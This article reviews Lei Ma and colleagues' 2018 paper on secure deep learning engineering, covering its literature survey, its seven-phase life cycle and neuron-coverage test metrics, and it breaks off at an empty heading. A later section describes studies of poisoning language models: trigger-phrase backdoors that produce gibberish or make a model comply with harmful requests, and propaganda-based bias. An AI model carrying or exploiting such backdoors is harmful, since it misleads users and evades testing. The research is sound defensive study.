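# "Secure Deep Learning Engineering" (2018): Lei Ma and co-authors' agenda for deep learning quality and security

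## The paper, its authors and its survey of 223 studies

*Secure Deep Learning Engineering* (2018), subtitled *A Software Quality Assurance Perspective*, is a short research paper on building and checking software that contains deep neural networks. Its ten authors posted it on 10 October 2018 on arXiv, a public archive where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. Deep learning was by then the usual method for recognising images and speech, and companies were putting it into cars and medical products. The authors argued that such software needs the same discipline as any other (requirements, tests, review, monitoring after release), but that existing software engineering methods must be adapted for it. They proposed secure deep learning engineering (SDLE), which applies knowledge of deep learning, software engineering and security at every stage of development. To make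 their case, they collected 223 papers, sorted them by topic, and set out a life cycle of seven phases with open questions for each.

Two of the ten authors, Jianxiong Yin and Simon See, worked at the chip company NVIDIA. The other eight were at universities: Lei Ma, Sen Chen, Qiang Hu, Felix Juefei-Xu, Bo Li, Yang Liu, Minhui Xue and Jianjun Zhao. Ma, the first author, received his doctorate in Tokyo in 2014 and joined Kyushu University in Japan three months after the paper came out. According to the University of Tokyo, he now holds posts there and at the University of Alberta.

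The paper seems never to have appeared in a reviewed journal or conference. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) still cited it as a preprint, and Ma and Liu, who co-wrote both papers, were well placed to know of any reviewed version. Liu, Ma and Zhao, three of the ten authors, published a different text under a similar title in 2019, *Secure Deep Learning Engineering: A Road Towards Quality Assurance of Intelligent Systems*. It takes up thirteen pages of *Formal Methods and Software Engineering* (2019), the proceedings of a conference on formal engineering methods in Shenzhen. It is probably the write-up of an invited talk, since it starts on page 3 of a volume that opens with one, and reviewers selected only 36 of the volume's 37 papers.

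### Decision logic that nobody wrote

A programmer who writes a tax calculator puts the rules into the code, such as which tax rate applies above a certain income. Ma and colleagues use the term "decision logic" for the rules a program uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone can read the tax calculator's decision logic in its code.

A deep neural network gets its decision logic from data. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The programmer chooses the number and kind of layers, and training sets the weights. During training, the network processes labelled examples while an algorithm measures how far the outputs are from the labels and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. What the network has learned is stored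 in these weights, often millions of them, which nobody can read as rules. Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky (2019), in *Formal methods and software engineering for DL*, concluded that because a network's behaviour depends mostly on its numerical values, engineers cannot verify it by analysing the program's control flow, as they would with other embedded software.

Software quality assurance means showing that a program meets its requirements. In safety-critical industries it follows written standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. According to teaching material from the University of Liverpool, these standards describe a sound development process, and the developer produces evidence of having followed it. One common piece of evidence is test coverage, the share of a program that the tests exercise. If the tests run eight of a function's ten lines, line coverage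 is 80 per cent, and the other two lines may contain a bug that the tests missed.

Code coverage is a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested, because the network does the same multiplications whatever an image shows, so a single image will run nearly every line of the code. In January 2019 the organisers of a workshop at AAAI, a large annual AI conference, called code coverage and traditional debugging "practically irrelevant" for machine learning systems. Ma and colleagues were more hopeful, and several of them were already designing kinds of coverage that count neurons instead of lines.

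Developers of neural networks relied on test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues write the quantity that a developer would like to know as

$$E(h) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x) = c(x)]$$

Here $h$ is the model, $c(x)$ is the correct label for input $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the inputs that the model will meet in future. Nobody has those inputs yet. So the developer holds back $m$ labelled examples from training and computes the share that the model gets right:

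$$\hat{E}(h) = \frac{|\{\, i : h(x_i) = c(x_i) \,\}|}{m}$$

The numerator counts the examples on which the model's answer matches the label. The measure is quick to compute and makes models easy to compare. It also needs no written specification, which is a large advantage in a task such as recognising pedestrians, where nobody can write one. But it estimates $E(h)$ well only if the examples resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. The organisers of DSML, a June 2018 workshop on dependable and secure machine learning, warned that both accidents and attackers break that assumption.

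### Crashes, hidden commands and single pixels

Ma and colleagues motivated their paper with failures of this kind. One was the one-pixel change: someone alters a single pixel of an image and an image classifier gives a different answer. This is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Zhang and colleagues state the property that such a model lacks. A model is locally robust at an input $x$ if, for every altered input $x'$,

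$$\|x - x'\|_p \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h(x')$$

The left side measures how far apart the two inputs are, and $\delta$ is the largest change under consideration. With $p = 0$, the distance is the number of elements that differ. If each pixel counts as one element, a successful one-pixel attack is therefore a violation at $\delta = 1$. Test accuracy does not reveal such violations. A network that correctly classifies 9,900 of 10,000 test images scores 99 per cent, even if changing a single pixel in any of those 9,900 could cause it to be misclassified.

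Hidden voice commands are a similar attack using sound. An attacker embeds an instruction in audio so that a voice assistant obeys it while people in the room notice nothing odd. Both cases are evasion attacks, which manipulate a trained model's inputs and leave the model unchanged. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by adding mislabelled images, so that the finished model misbehaves. Test accuracy is a weak safeguard here too, because the test examples may come from the same tampered collection or include none of the rare inputs the attacker is targeting. The organisers of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning* linked such weaknesses to the fact that researchers originally designed these algorithms for benign settings, in which training and test data come from the same source and nobody interferes with either.

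The crashes of self-driving cars are the gravest of the paper's cases and the hardest to interpret. Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, likewise opened with the Uber car that killed a pedestrian that year. According to the press report they cite, the car's software detected the pedestrian but the car did not swerve. If so, at least part of the fault lay in how the rest of the system responded to the detection. The crash therefore fits an argument for engineering the whole system, but it is poor evidence about neural networks in particular.

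### How the authors gathered and sorted the papers

The survey had two research questions. The first was which topics researchers had concentrated on and what challenges those topics shared. The second was what secure deep learning engineering consists of and where it should go next.

The authors used a crawler to automatically collect listings of conference papers from 2000 onwards, then filtered the results by keyword. They added relevant works cited by the remaining papers, but did not follow the references in those added works. Three authors then independently labelled the papers by topic. The authors published the collection online as the *SDLE Paper Repository*.

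| Topic | Paper, October 2018 | Repository, version 1.1 | Repository, later page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy | 86 | 86 | 89 |
| Interpretability and understanding | 65 | 65 | 66 |
| Testing and verification | 53 | 53 | 55 |
| Datasets | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| Sum | 221 | 223 | 229 |

The paper's four category counts add up to 221, two short of its stated total of 223. Version 1.1 of the repository lists 19 dataset papers instead of 17, which brings the total to 223, so the 17 is most likely an error. A later page of the *SDLE Paper Repository* lists six more papers, three of them on security and privacy. These differences do not affect the paper's argument, but they matter to anyone citing the survey's counts.

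### What the counts can support

Of the studies in the survey, 39 per cent were on security and privacy and 24 per cent on testing and verification. Other surveys also show that the work on testing and verification was recent. Hains and colleagues found about two papers a year on the safety of deep learning from 2003 to 2014, then three in 2015, seven in 2016 and sixteen in 2017. Zhang and colleagues collected 144 papers on testing machine learning up to mid-2019 and found that 85 per cent had appeared since 2016.

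The exact proportions deserve less trust, because the categories overlap. For example, a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others studies "ground-truth" adversarial examples, meaning the smallest changes that fool a given network. It is about attacks, but its purpose is to let people verify defences. Hains and colleagues filed it under attacks, but another reader could just as reasonably file it under verification. Ma and colleagues give no detailed rules for what counted as relevant. They also give no agreement statistic, the usual measure of how often independent labellers chose the same category beyond what chance would produce. If 12 borderline papers moved from security to verification, the gap between the two would shrink from 33 papers to 9.

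The 2018 search started from conferences and followed references for one step. Such a search tends to miss preprints, and much of this literature was still in preprint form in 2018. Zhang and colleagues, who published four inclusion criteria, found 50 of their 144 papers, about a third, through 81 keyword searches across Google Scholar, the bibliography DBLP and arXiv. They found another 59 by following references until nothing new turned up, and 35 by writing to researchers whose papers they had already found. The 2018 crawler went through whole conferences instead of using keywords, so it need not have found the same fraction.

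Finer categories would also have helped. Zhang and colleagues could report that around 120 of their papers dealt with supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and only one with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Ma and colleagues' four broad categories could not have shown gaps of that sort, and the open questions they list for each phase of development rest largely on their own judgement and on what they call "in-company" experience. That experience may well be the most valuable thing in the paper, since few academics in 2018 had watched companies put neural networks into products, but readers cannot check it. Ma and five of the co-authors had also just published DeepGauge, a set of coverage measures for neural networks, so they were not disinterested judges of what the field lacked. Their list of gaps is best read as expert opinion with references.

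### Whether it was the first study of its kind

The authors called their work the first of its kind. The fullest wording, in the repository, is "first large-scale empirical study" from the viewpoint of quality assurance, and the claim needs most of those qualifiers.

The idea of combining the three fields predates the paper. On 3 February 2018, eight months before the preprint, AAAI hosted a workshop on dependable and secure machine learning, whose organisers set out to combine machine learning, software engineering "with emphasis on quality", security and game theory. The ten papers in AAAI's *Engineering Dependable and Secure Machine Learning Systems* include one on testing learning software by comparing several implementations of the same algorithm, one on defending neural networks by switching between models so that an attacker has no fixed target, and a field test of poaching predictions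 in Uganda. The papers were only loosely related, and the workshop did not produce a synthesis.

Surveys had also appeared earlier in 2018. In April, Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky, who worked at or with Huawei's research centre in Paris, presented the five-page *Towards formal methods and software engineering for deep learning* (2018) at SysCon, an IEEE systems conference. Its subtitle lists security, safety and productivity in developing deep learning systems, which is close to the SDLE programme. The same month, Masuda, Ono and colleagues covered quality in the six-page *A Survey of Software Quality for Machine Learning Applications* (2018). *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) followed in July and classified threats and defences.

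The claim holds up best on scale. Even the enlarged version that Hains and colleagues issued in January 2019 has only 51 references, which don't include DeepGauge, while the SDLE collection has 223 papers. None of the earlier efforts seems to have mapped so many papers onto a complete development process either. The word "empirical" fits less well, since the study counts publications and doesn't measure anything about deep learning software itself.

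Others soon made similar claims. Two months later, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) covered verification, testing, attacks and interpretability in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of assurance methods for each stage of development, also claimed to be the first of its kind. Ma and Liu later described the SDLE paper more modestly. Their 2019 survey with Zhang and Harman lists it with those of Hains and Huang as one of three surveys of secure deep learning that treat testing as one assurance technique among several.

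## The seven-phase life cycle and its open questions

Besides the survey, *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* contains a model of how deep learning software is built. Ma and colleagues define SDLE, their combination of the three fields, as an engineering discipline for producing such software, from requirements to maintenance. They use "secure" more broadly than usual, to cover ordinary reliability as well as defence against attackers, and their argument about security depends on this broader meaning.

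Their life cycle has seven phases. Most have a counterpart in ordinary software development, but the work in them differs because people no longer write the decision logic.

| Phase | Ordinary software | Deep learning software | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement analysis | Rules the program must follow | A target for average performance | How can engineers state more than an average, precisely enough to test? |
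| Data and label collection | No direct counterpart | Labelled examples carry the knowledge of the task | Are the data representative, correctly labelled and free of tampering? |
| Network design and training program | Programmers write the decision logic | Programmers write a program that will learn it | How can they find a bug that only makes the model a little worse? |
| Runtime training | A compiler translates the code | An algorithm sets the weights, partly at random | How can they notice trouble during a run and trace its source? |
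| Testing and verification | Testers compare outputs with a specification | Testers mostly measure accuracy on held-back examples | How much testing is enough, and can proofs cope with large networks? |
| Deployment | Developers package the program for each platform | Developers compress and convert the model | Does the model on the device behave like the one they tested? |
| Evolution and maintenance | Programmers edit the code | Developers collect new data and train again | How can they remove one failure without causing others? |

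To see what can go wrong, suppose a company is building a phone app for family doctors. The doctor photographs a mark on a patient's skin, and a neural network classifies it as harmless or as suspicious enough to refer to a dermatologist.

### Requirements and data

The company requires the network to correctly classify 99 per cent of 10,000 held-back photographs. An ordinary program might be required to flag every mark wider than six millimetres, which a tester can check case by case. Nobody can write rules like that for recognising skin cancer, so the company has to specify an accuracy rate instead.

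Overall accuracy can hide serious errors. If 200 of the 10,000 photographs show melanomas, a network that calls everything harmless scores 98 per cent. A network that misses half the melanomas and gets everything else right scores 99 per cent and meets the requirement. The company could add a separate target for melanomas, but it would then have to think of every other case that needs one, such as dark skin, children and scars.

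In *Quality Assurance Challenges for Machine Learning Software Applications*, Al Alamin and Uddin (2021) found the same difficulty in the wider literature. Developers struggle to define the expected behaviour of a learned system, and that behaviour can change with the data. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) called the specifications of such systems "inherently difficult to pin down" in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, a report on a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation.

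One partial answer is to write requirements for the data instead. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, describe a project on detecting pedestrians at crossings. Its researchers started with the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and used them to derive requirements for the training data, which had to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the skin app, balance might mean a minimum number of melanomas on dark skin, which an engineer can check by counting. Chen and Babar point out that the pedestrian project gave much less guidance on building the model itself.

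Suppose the company then gets its photographs from one hospital, where nurses draw an ink circle around any mark that worries them. The network may learn to recognise the ink. It will still do well on the test photographs, which come from the same hospital, but it will fail when family doctors use it, because they draw no circles.

Wrong labels cause a different problem. If 2 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a network that diagnoses every patient correctly scores 98 per cent and fails the requirement, while one that reproduces the labellers' mistakes can pass. Chen and Babar describe a "data linter", software that scans training data for miscoded values, outliers and packaging errors. It might well catch an age entered as 420, but not a plausible wrong diagnosis, which looks just like a correct one.

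Ma and colleagues were right to give data collection its own phase. Al Alamin and Uddin spread 31 challenges across the six traditional phases of software development and filed only five under data. The ink circle could ruin the product, but it has no obvious place in that scheme.

### From the training program to the phone

The developers next choose a kind of network and write the training program, usually using a framework (a software library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch). They also decide how many times the program will go through the photographs and how much each correction may change the weights. The program is ordinary code and can have ordinary bugs, but the symptoms of those bugs are different.

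Suppose the program swaps red and blue when it reads the photographs. It still runs without crashing, but the network learns from bluish skin and reaches 97 per cent accuracy instead of 99. The developers can see that accuracy is low, though the cause could be the photographs, the labels, the network's design or the framework. Zhang and colleagues call low accuracy "typically a composite effect" of several such components, which makes it hard to test them separately.

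Training resembles compiling, since it turns what the developers wrote into something that runs. But a compiler normally gives the same result each time, whereas training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same photographs may both reach 99 per cent accuracy and fail on different patients. Al Alamin and Uddin list this randomness as a reason developers find faults hard to reproduce. A run can also go wrong gradually, as the network memorises its training photographs and gets worse on new ones.

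After a network is trained, testers need correct answers to compare its outputs with. In ordinary software, these come from the specification. Zhang and colleagues discuss the lack of them as the "oracle problem". Companies build learned systems for questions whose answers are hard to find, so testers have trouble finding them too. Testers can avoid part of the problem by comparing outputs with each other. For example, rotating a photograph by 90 degrees should not change the diagnosis, and testers can check this without knowing the correct diagnosis.

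Ma and colleagues complained that AI researchers mostly used "testing" to mean measuring accuracy on held-back data. They wanted the word to have its wider meaning from software engineering, which includes checking robustness, searching for defects, and measuring properties such as speed. Verification goes further and proves a property mathematically, for instance that no change to the input below a certain size alters the network's answer. Such a proof usually covers only one image and one kind of change. The coverage measures that count neurons were meant to show how much testing is enough.

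After the network passes its tests on a powerful server, two steps change the model so that the app can run on phones. One is model conversion, which moves a trained model from one framework or platform to another, such as from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite for Android phones. The converter replaces each operation with the nearest equivalent on the new platform, and the equivalents may round numbers or resize images slightly differently.

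Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. A simple version picks a step size $s$ and replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of it:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q, \qquad |w - \hat{w}| \le s/2$$

The phone stores the whole number $q$ in 8 bits instead of the 32 used for $w$, so the weights need about a quarter of the space. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and $q$ runs from −127 to 127, then $s$ is about 0.008 and rounding changes no weight by more than about 0.004. These small errors often cancel out across millions of weights, but not for every photograph. A melanoma that scored 0.503 on the server may score 0.498 on the phone, and if the threshold is 0.5, the app classifies it as harmless. Overall accuracy might hardly change, so developers have to test again on the phone and compare the two models' results photograph by photograph.

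After release, new phones arrive with different cameras, and doctors start to photograph kinds of skin that the hospital rarely saw. Zhang and colleagues distinguish offline testing, on stored data before release, from online testing, on the system in use. Online testing can reveal problems that stored data miss, but it needs feedback, which is slow in medicine. A biopsy result may take weeks, and a patient whom the app has wrongly reassured may never have a biopsy. Chen and Babar mention MLDEMON, a monitoring method for cases like this, where correct labels are scarce. Its developers tested it on eight realistic data streams.

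When the company finds a weakness, it collects more photographs and trains again. A programmer can fix a bug in ordinary code by changing a few lines, but retraining can change every weight. Suppose the old version misclassified 100 of the 10,000 test photographs and the new one misclassifies 80. The new version is more accurate overall, but 50 of its 80 errors may be on photographs that the old version classified correctly.

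### Security as a question of quality

Ma and colleagues placed attacks on deep learning within this life cycle, with poisoning entering through training and evasion through testing and deployment. They saw no end to the cycle in which researchers publish an attack, others publish a defence, and somebody breaks the defence. They argued that many security problems in deep learning are linked to poor quality assurance, and that better engineering should therefore prevent problems that one defence after another had failed to stop.

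Some attacks fit this argument well. Chen and Babar describe an attack on Microsoft's deep learning framework CNTK in which the attacker used a memory flaw in a third-party library to make the system misclassify inputs in a chosen way. The flaw was an ordinary software bug of the kind that conventional quality assurance is meant to find.

The argument is much weaker if "quality" means meeting an accuracy target. The skin app's 99 per cent requirement allows 100 failures in 10,000 photographs. A typical patient faces a 1 per cent risk of error, but an attacker can search for the photographs on which the app fails. For example, a clinic that earns a fee for every referral might look for harmless marks that the app wrongly flags. Even if it searches blindly, with an independent 1 per cent chance of an error on each attempt, its chance of finding at least one error in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$,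 or about 63 per cent.

The clinic can also alter its photographs, which takes it outside the 10,000 altogether. A stricter measure, robust accuracy, counts a photograph $x_i$ only if the network $h$ gives the correct label $c(x_i)$ for every version of it within a distance $\delta$:

$$A_\delta = \frac{|\{\, i : h(x') = c(x_i) \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\|_p \le \delta \,\}|}{m}$$

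Here $m$ is the number of photographs. Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and it can be zero even when ordinary accuracy is perfect. So high average quality does not guarantee good quality in the worst case.

Ma and colleagues can fairly reply that they never equated quality with accuracy. They also asked for robustness testing and rigorous guarantees, and an app with zero robust accuracy would fail quality assurance as they understood it.

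The reply works, but it makes the claim that better quality assurance improves security true almost by definition, because quality assurance now includes the search for attacks. The claim still makes a practical point about timing. If nobody recorded where the training photographs came from, testers in the fifth phase can do little about poisoning in the second.

Some attacks also need no defect. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries to a model and trains a copy on the answers. The more accurate the model is, the better the copy. Chen and Babar report that, in one study, returning only the label instead of the probabilities did not prevent extraction. Ma and colleagues were therefore right to write "many" security problems rather than "all".

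The cycle of attack and defence has continued. Chen and Babar compared it to a game of cat and mouse, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes poisoned data, hidden backdoors and tampered models as threats to current generative AI.

### Training data and requirements in 2025 and 2026

The question about tampered data has become harder since 2018 because developers now train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training text, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

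Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

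For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016 per cent. A rule requiring 99.999 per cent of the training text to be clean would have allowed six times that amount. As with the skin app, a requirement that sounds strict as a percentage can leave an attacker plenty of room. Ordinary testing would also be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, since testers don't know the trigger.

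Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during training. But they found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, which offers some hope for defence.

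Other kinds of poisoning behave differently, so no single limit on poisoned data is likely to suit them all. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) covers attacks that use public discussions to spread text favouring one person or product over another, with no trigger needed. When 0.1 per cent of the tokens were poisoned, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the attacker's choice 73.9 per cent of the time, against 55.3 per cent for a clean model. About 40 per cent of that shift remained after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15 per cent of the shift remained. The trend is encouraging, but it may not continue in larger models, since all of these are small by current standards. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*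 (2026) adds that sensitivity depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size, though its experiments measured general damage to a model's predictions on clean text, not hidden triggers.

Recent work on requirements has shifted from the targets themselves to the evidence that systems meet them. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey of language models that write, repair and analyse code, concludes that "credible evidence must match the deployment claim". Tests, code analysers and language models used as judges all help, but none is sufficient alone. The survey recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it, with explicit assumptions about what attackers can do.

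The same principle would help with the skin app. If the company claims that family doctors can rely on the app, 99 per cent accuracy on one hospital's photographs, measured on a server, is evidence for a different claim. The company needs results from family practices, on phones, after quantization, and with altered photographs if anyone stands to gain from altering them. Applying the principle would show the gap between claim and evidence, which the original accuracy target did not, though it wouldn't determine how many missed melanomas are acceptable.

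### What later surveys took from the paper

Chen and Babar gave the 2018 paper its most generous reception, calling it the first work to address the common challenges of quality assurance for deep learning. They drew on its life cycle and its finding that researchers still poorly understood how deep learning bugs occur. They criticised the 2019 paper by Liu, Ma and Zhao for presenting SDLE as a future approach without identifying "actionable items". The criticism largely applies to the 2018 paper too. The skin app's developers could use its seven phases to see where to look for problems, but not to decide which test to run or what result to accept.

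Other reviewers overlooked the preprint. Al Alamin and Uddin wrote in 2021 that they knew of no research giving a holistic view of quality assurance challenges across the phases of development. They did not cite the preprint, although it had attempted something very similar three years earlier. The 2019 paper was easier to find and cite because it had appeared in conference proceedings. Giray's review, *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020), cites the 2019 paper, and Chen and Babar chose it over the preprint for their table of earlier surveys.

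## Test coverage for neural networks and the dispute over its value, 2017 to 2026

For its testing phase, *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* left open how to measure whether developers have tested a network enough, saying that how to design such a criterion "still remains unclear".

A good coverage measure must rise when new tests reach behaviour that the old ones missed, so that developers can follow their progress and know when to stop. Test sets that score higher must also be better at exposing failures, or there is no reason to care about the score. Most of the dispute since 2017 has been about this second requirement.

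### Neuron coverage and the clown

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed the first coverage measure for neural networks. They had found that, for most of the networks they tried, a single random input ran all of the code but activated less than a tenth of the neurons. They count a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a threshold $t$. For a test set $T$ and a network whose neurons form the set $N$, neuron coverage is

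$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{\, n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T \,\}|}{|N|}$$

where $\mathrm{out}(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. If the tests activate five of eight neurons, coverage is 62.5 per cent. The formula printed in the paper has "for all" inputs instead of "at least one", which must be a slip, because extra tests could then only lower coverage.

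To explain why coverage matters, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Ordinary tests will rarely include a clown, so nobody will notice if the network mistakes a clown for a car. The example doesn't quite fit neuron coverage, which counts neurons individually, because the failure comes from a combination of neurons. An ordinary face and a red car would together activate both neurons, so both would count as covered without a clown in the test set.

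DeepXplore is also a program for generating tests. It needs several networks trained for the same task and an input $x$ that all of them assign to the same class $c$. It then changes the input step by step to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, $j$ is one network picked at random, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The first two terms favor inputs on which network $j$ disagrees with the others, the third favors inputs that raise coverage, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. The method uses disagreement to find likely errors without correct labels. If two steering networks turn left and a third turns right, one of them is probably wrong, but the method misses mistakes that all the networks share.

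Across 15 networks, the program took about a second on a laptop to find each input that made the networks disagree. One steering network turned left when shown a photograph of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker copy. These failures are real, but the program was searching for disagreement and coverage at once, so its success is weak evidence that coverage leads testers to failures. Pei and colleagues also noted that high coverage alone might not produce many errors.

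### DeepGauge's ranges and corners

In *DeepGauge* (March 2018), Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues objected that one threshold cannot suit every neuron, since some outputs vary little around a high value and others vary widely around a low one. They ran the training data through the network, recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output ($\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$), and measured how much of that range the tests covered and how often they produced outputs outside it.

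For k-multisection neuron coverage, they divide each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections $S_1^n, \dots, S_k^n$ and compute the share of all sections that the tests reach:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T, k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{\, i : \mathrm{out}(n, x) \in S_i^n \text{ for some } x \in T \,\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

Outputs outside the range lie in what they call corner-case regions, one below and one above for each neuron. Let $L$ be the set of neurons that some test pushes below $\mathrm{low}_n$, and $U$ the set that some test pushes above $\mathrm{high}_n$. Neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage are then

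$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2 \times |N|}, \qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

Suppose a neuron's outputs on the training data run from 0 to 10, and this range is divided into $k = 5$ sections, each 2 wide. Four tests give outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. The 1 falls in the first section and the 3 and 3.5 fall in the second, so the tests cover two of the five sections, or 40 per cent. The 12 covers the upper of the neuron's two corner regions. For this neuron alone, boundary coverage is 50 per cent and strong activation coverage is 100 per cent. None of these figures depends on whether the network classified the inputs correctly.

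Top-$k$ neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test. A companion measure counts the different patterns of top-$k$ neurons that the tests produce.

Full boundary coverage is often impossible. All the networks in the DeepGauge experiments use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. If a ReLU neuron gave zero for any training image, no test can make its output lower, so its lower corner can't be covered.

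### Twice as many inputs

Ma and colleagues tried the measures on five networks. Three small ones (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and two large ones (VGG-19 and ResNet-50) sort photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. The researchers measured coverage with ordinary test images, added an equal number of adversarial examples from one attack method, and measured again. LeNet-4, with 148 neurons, gave these results for the four attacks:

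| Measure on LeNet-4 (%) | Original tests | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section coverage, 10,000 sections | 39.7 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 50.1 |
| Boundary coverage | 9.1 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 16.2 | 10.5 |
| Strong activation coverage | 13.5 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 64.9 |

DeepXplore's neuron coverage barely changed when Ma and co-authors added the same adversarial examples. They concluded that higher coverage by their own criteria may indicate a higher chance of detecting defects, but cautioned that more coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects.

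However, the enlarged MNIST sets held 20,000 inputs instead of 10,000, and adding inputs can never lower any of these measures. Size alone can raise coverage substantially. If a neuron's outputs were spread evenly over a range divided into $k$ sections, $M$ inputs would on average cover a fraction $1 - (1 - 1/k)^M$ of them. With 10,000 sections, average coverage would be about 63 per cent for 10,000 inputs and 86 per cent for 20,000.

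The larger test set probably explains much of the first row of the table, where all four attacks add between 10 and 13 points. It cannot explain the third row, where JSMA raises strong activation coverage from 20 neurons to 41 and CW leaves it at 20, because both attacks add 10,000 inputs. So the corner measures also respond to the kind of input. Ma and colleagues call CW arguably the most effective attack for fooling networks with minimal changes, yet developers could add thousands of CW examples to their tests and see no change in strong activation coverage.

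### DeepMutation, DeepCT and DeepHunter

Ma worked with overlapping groups of collaborators on three more tools in 2018. One of them, DeepMutation, assesses test data by planting faults in a network rather than by counting neurons. It mislabels training data or disturbs weights, for example, and records how many of the faulty versions behave differently from the original on the tests. If most of them behave the same, the tests are probably too weak to expose real faults either.

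DeepCT partly solves the problem of the clown by counting combinations of neurons within a layer. A layer of 100 neurons, each either on or off, has $2^{100}$ possible states, far too many to test. But it has only 4,950 pairs of neurons with four states each, or 19,800 combinations, and a modest number of well-chosen inputs can cover many of them.

DeepHunter uses coverage to guide its search for failures. It is a fuzzer, a program that makes many small changes to existing inputs and watches for errors. It changes an image in ways that should not affect the network's answer, such as a slight rotation, and records a failure if the answer changes. If the new image raises coverage, DeepHunter keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

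None of this work can be a result of the 2018 agenda, because *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* already cites DeepMutation, DeepCT and the DeepHunter preprint. It lists unsolved testing problems in four areas (criteria, test generation, the quality of test data, and robustness and vulnerabilities), and for each area it cites at least one paper that Ma had co-written. The authors had already begun the programme they were describing.

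### Controlling for size

DeepXplore and DeepGauge both won awards at the conferences where they appeared, and other groups soon examined the assumption behind them. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) compared the effect of adding adversarial examples with that of adding the same number of ordinary photographs, a comparison DeepGauge lacked. Section coverage on a ResNet-20 network was 58.53 per cent with 5,000 ordinary photographs. It rose to 63.83 per cent when they added 5,000 adversarial examples, and to 64.50 per cent when they instead added 5,000 more ordinary photographs.

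They then held size constant by building 500 test sets of equal size for each combination of network, dataset and attack. The sets had different shares of adversarial examples, and they checked whether coverage rose with the share. Section coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share (0.4 or more) in only one of 29 combinations, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best among the measures that count neurons, reaching 0.4 in five combinations, which is consistent with its uneven response to the attacks on LeNet-4.

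Surprise coverage, a measure from another group, looked more promising. It is based on how much a network's internal activity on the tests differs from its activity on the training data. One version correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial examples for five of nine network-dataset pairs. But the result depended on the cut-off above which an input counts as too strange to be relevant. When Chen and colleagues lowered the cut-off, the correlation for ResNet-20 under the FGSM attack went from 0.71 to −0.86. Developers have no guide to choosing the cut-off, which makes the score hard to rely on.

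### Coverage and robustness

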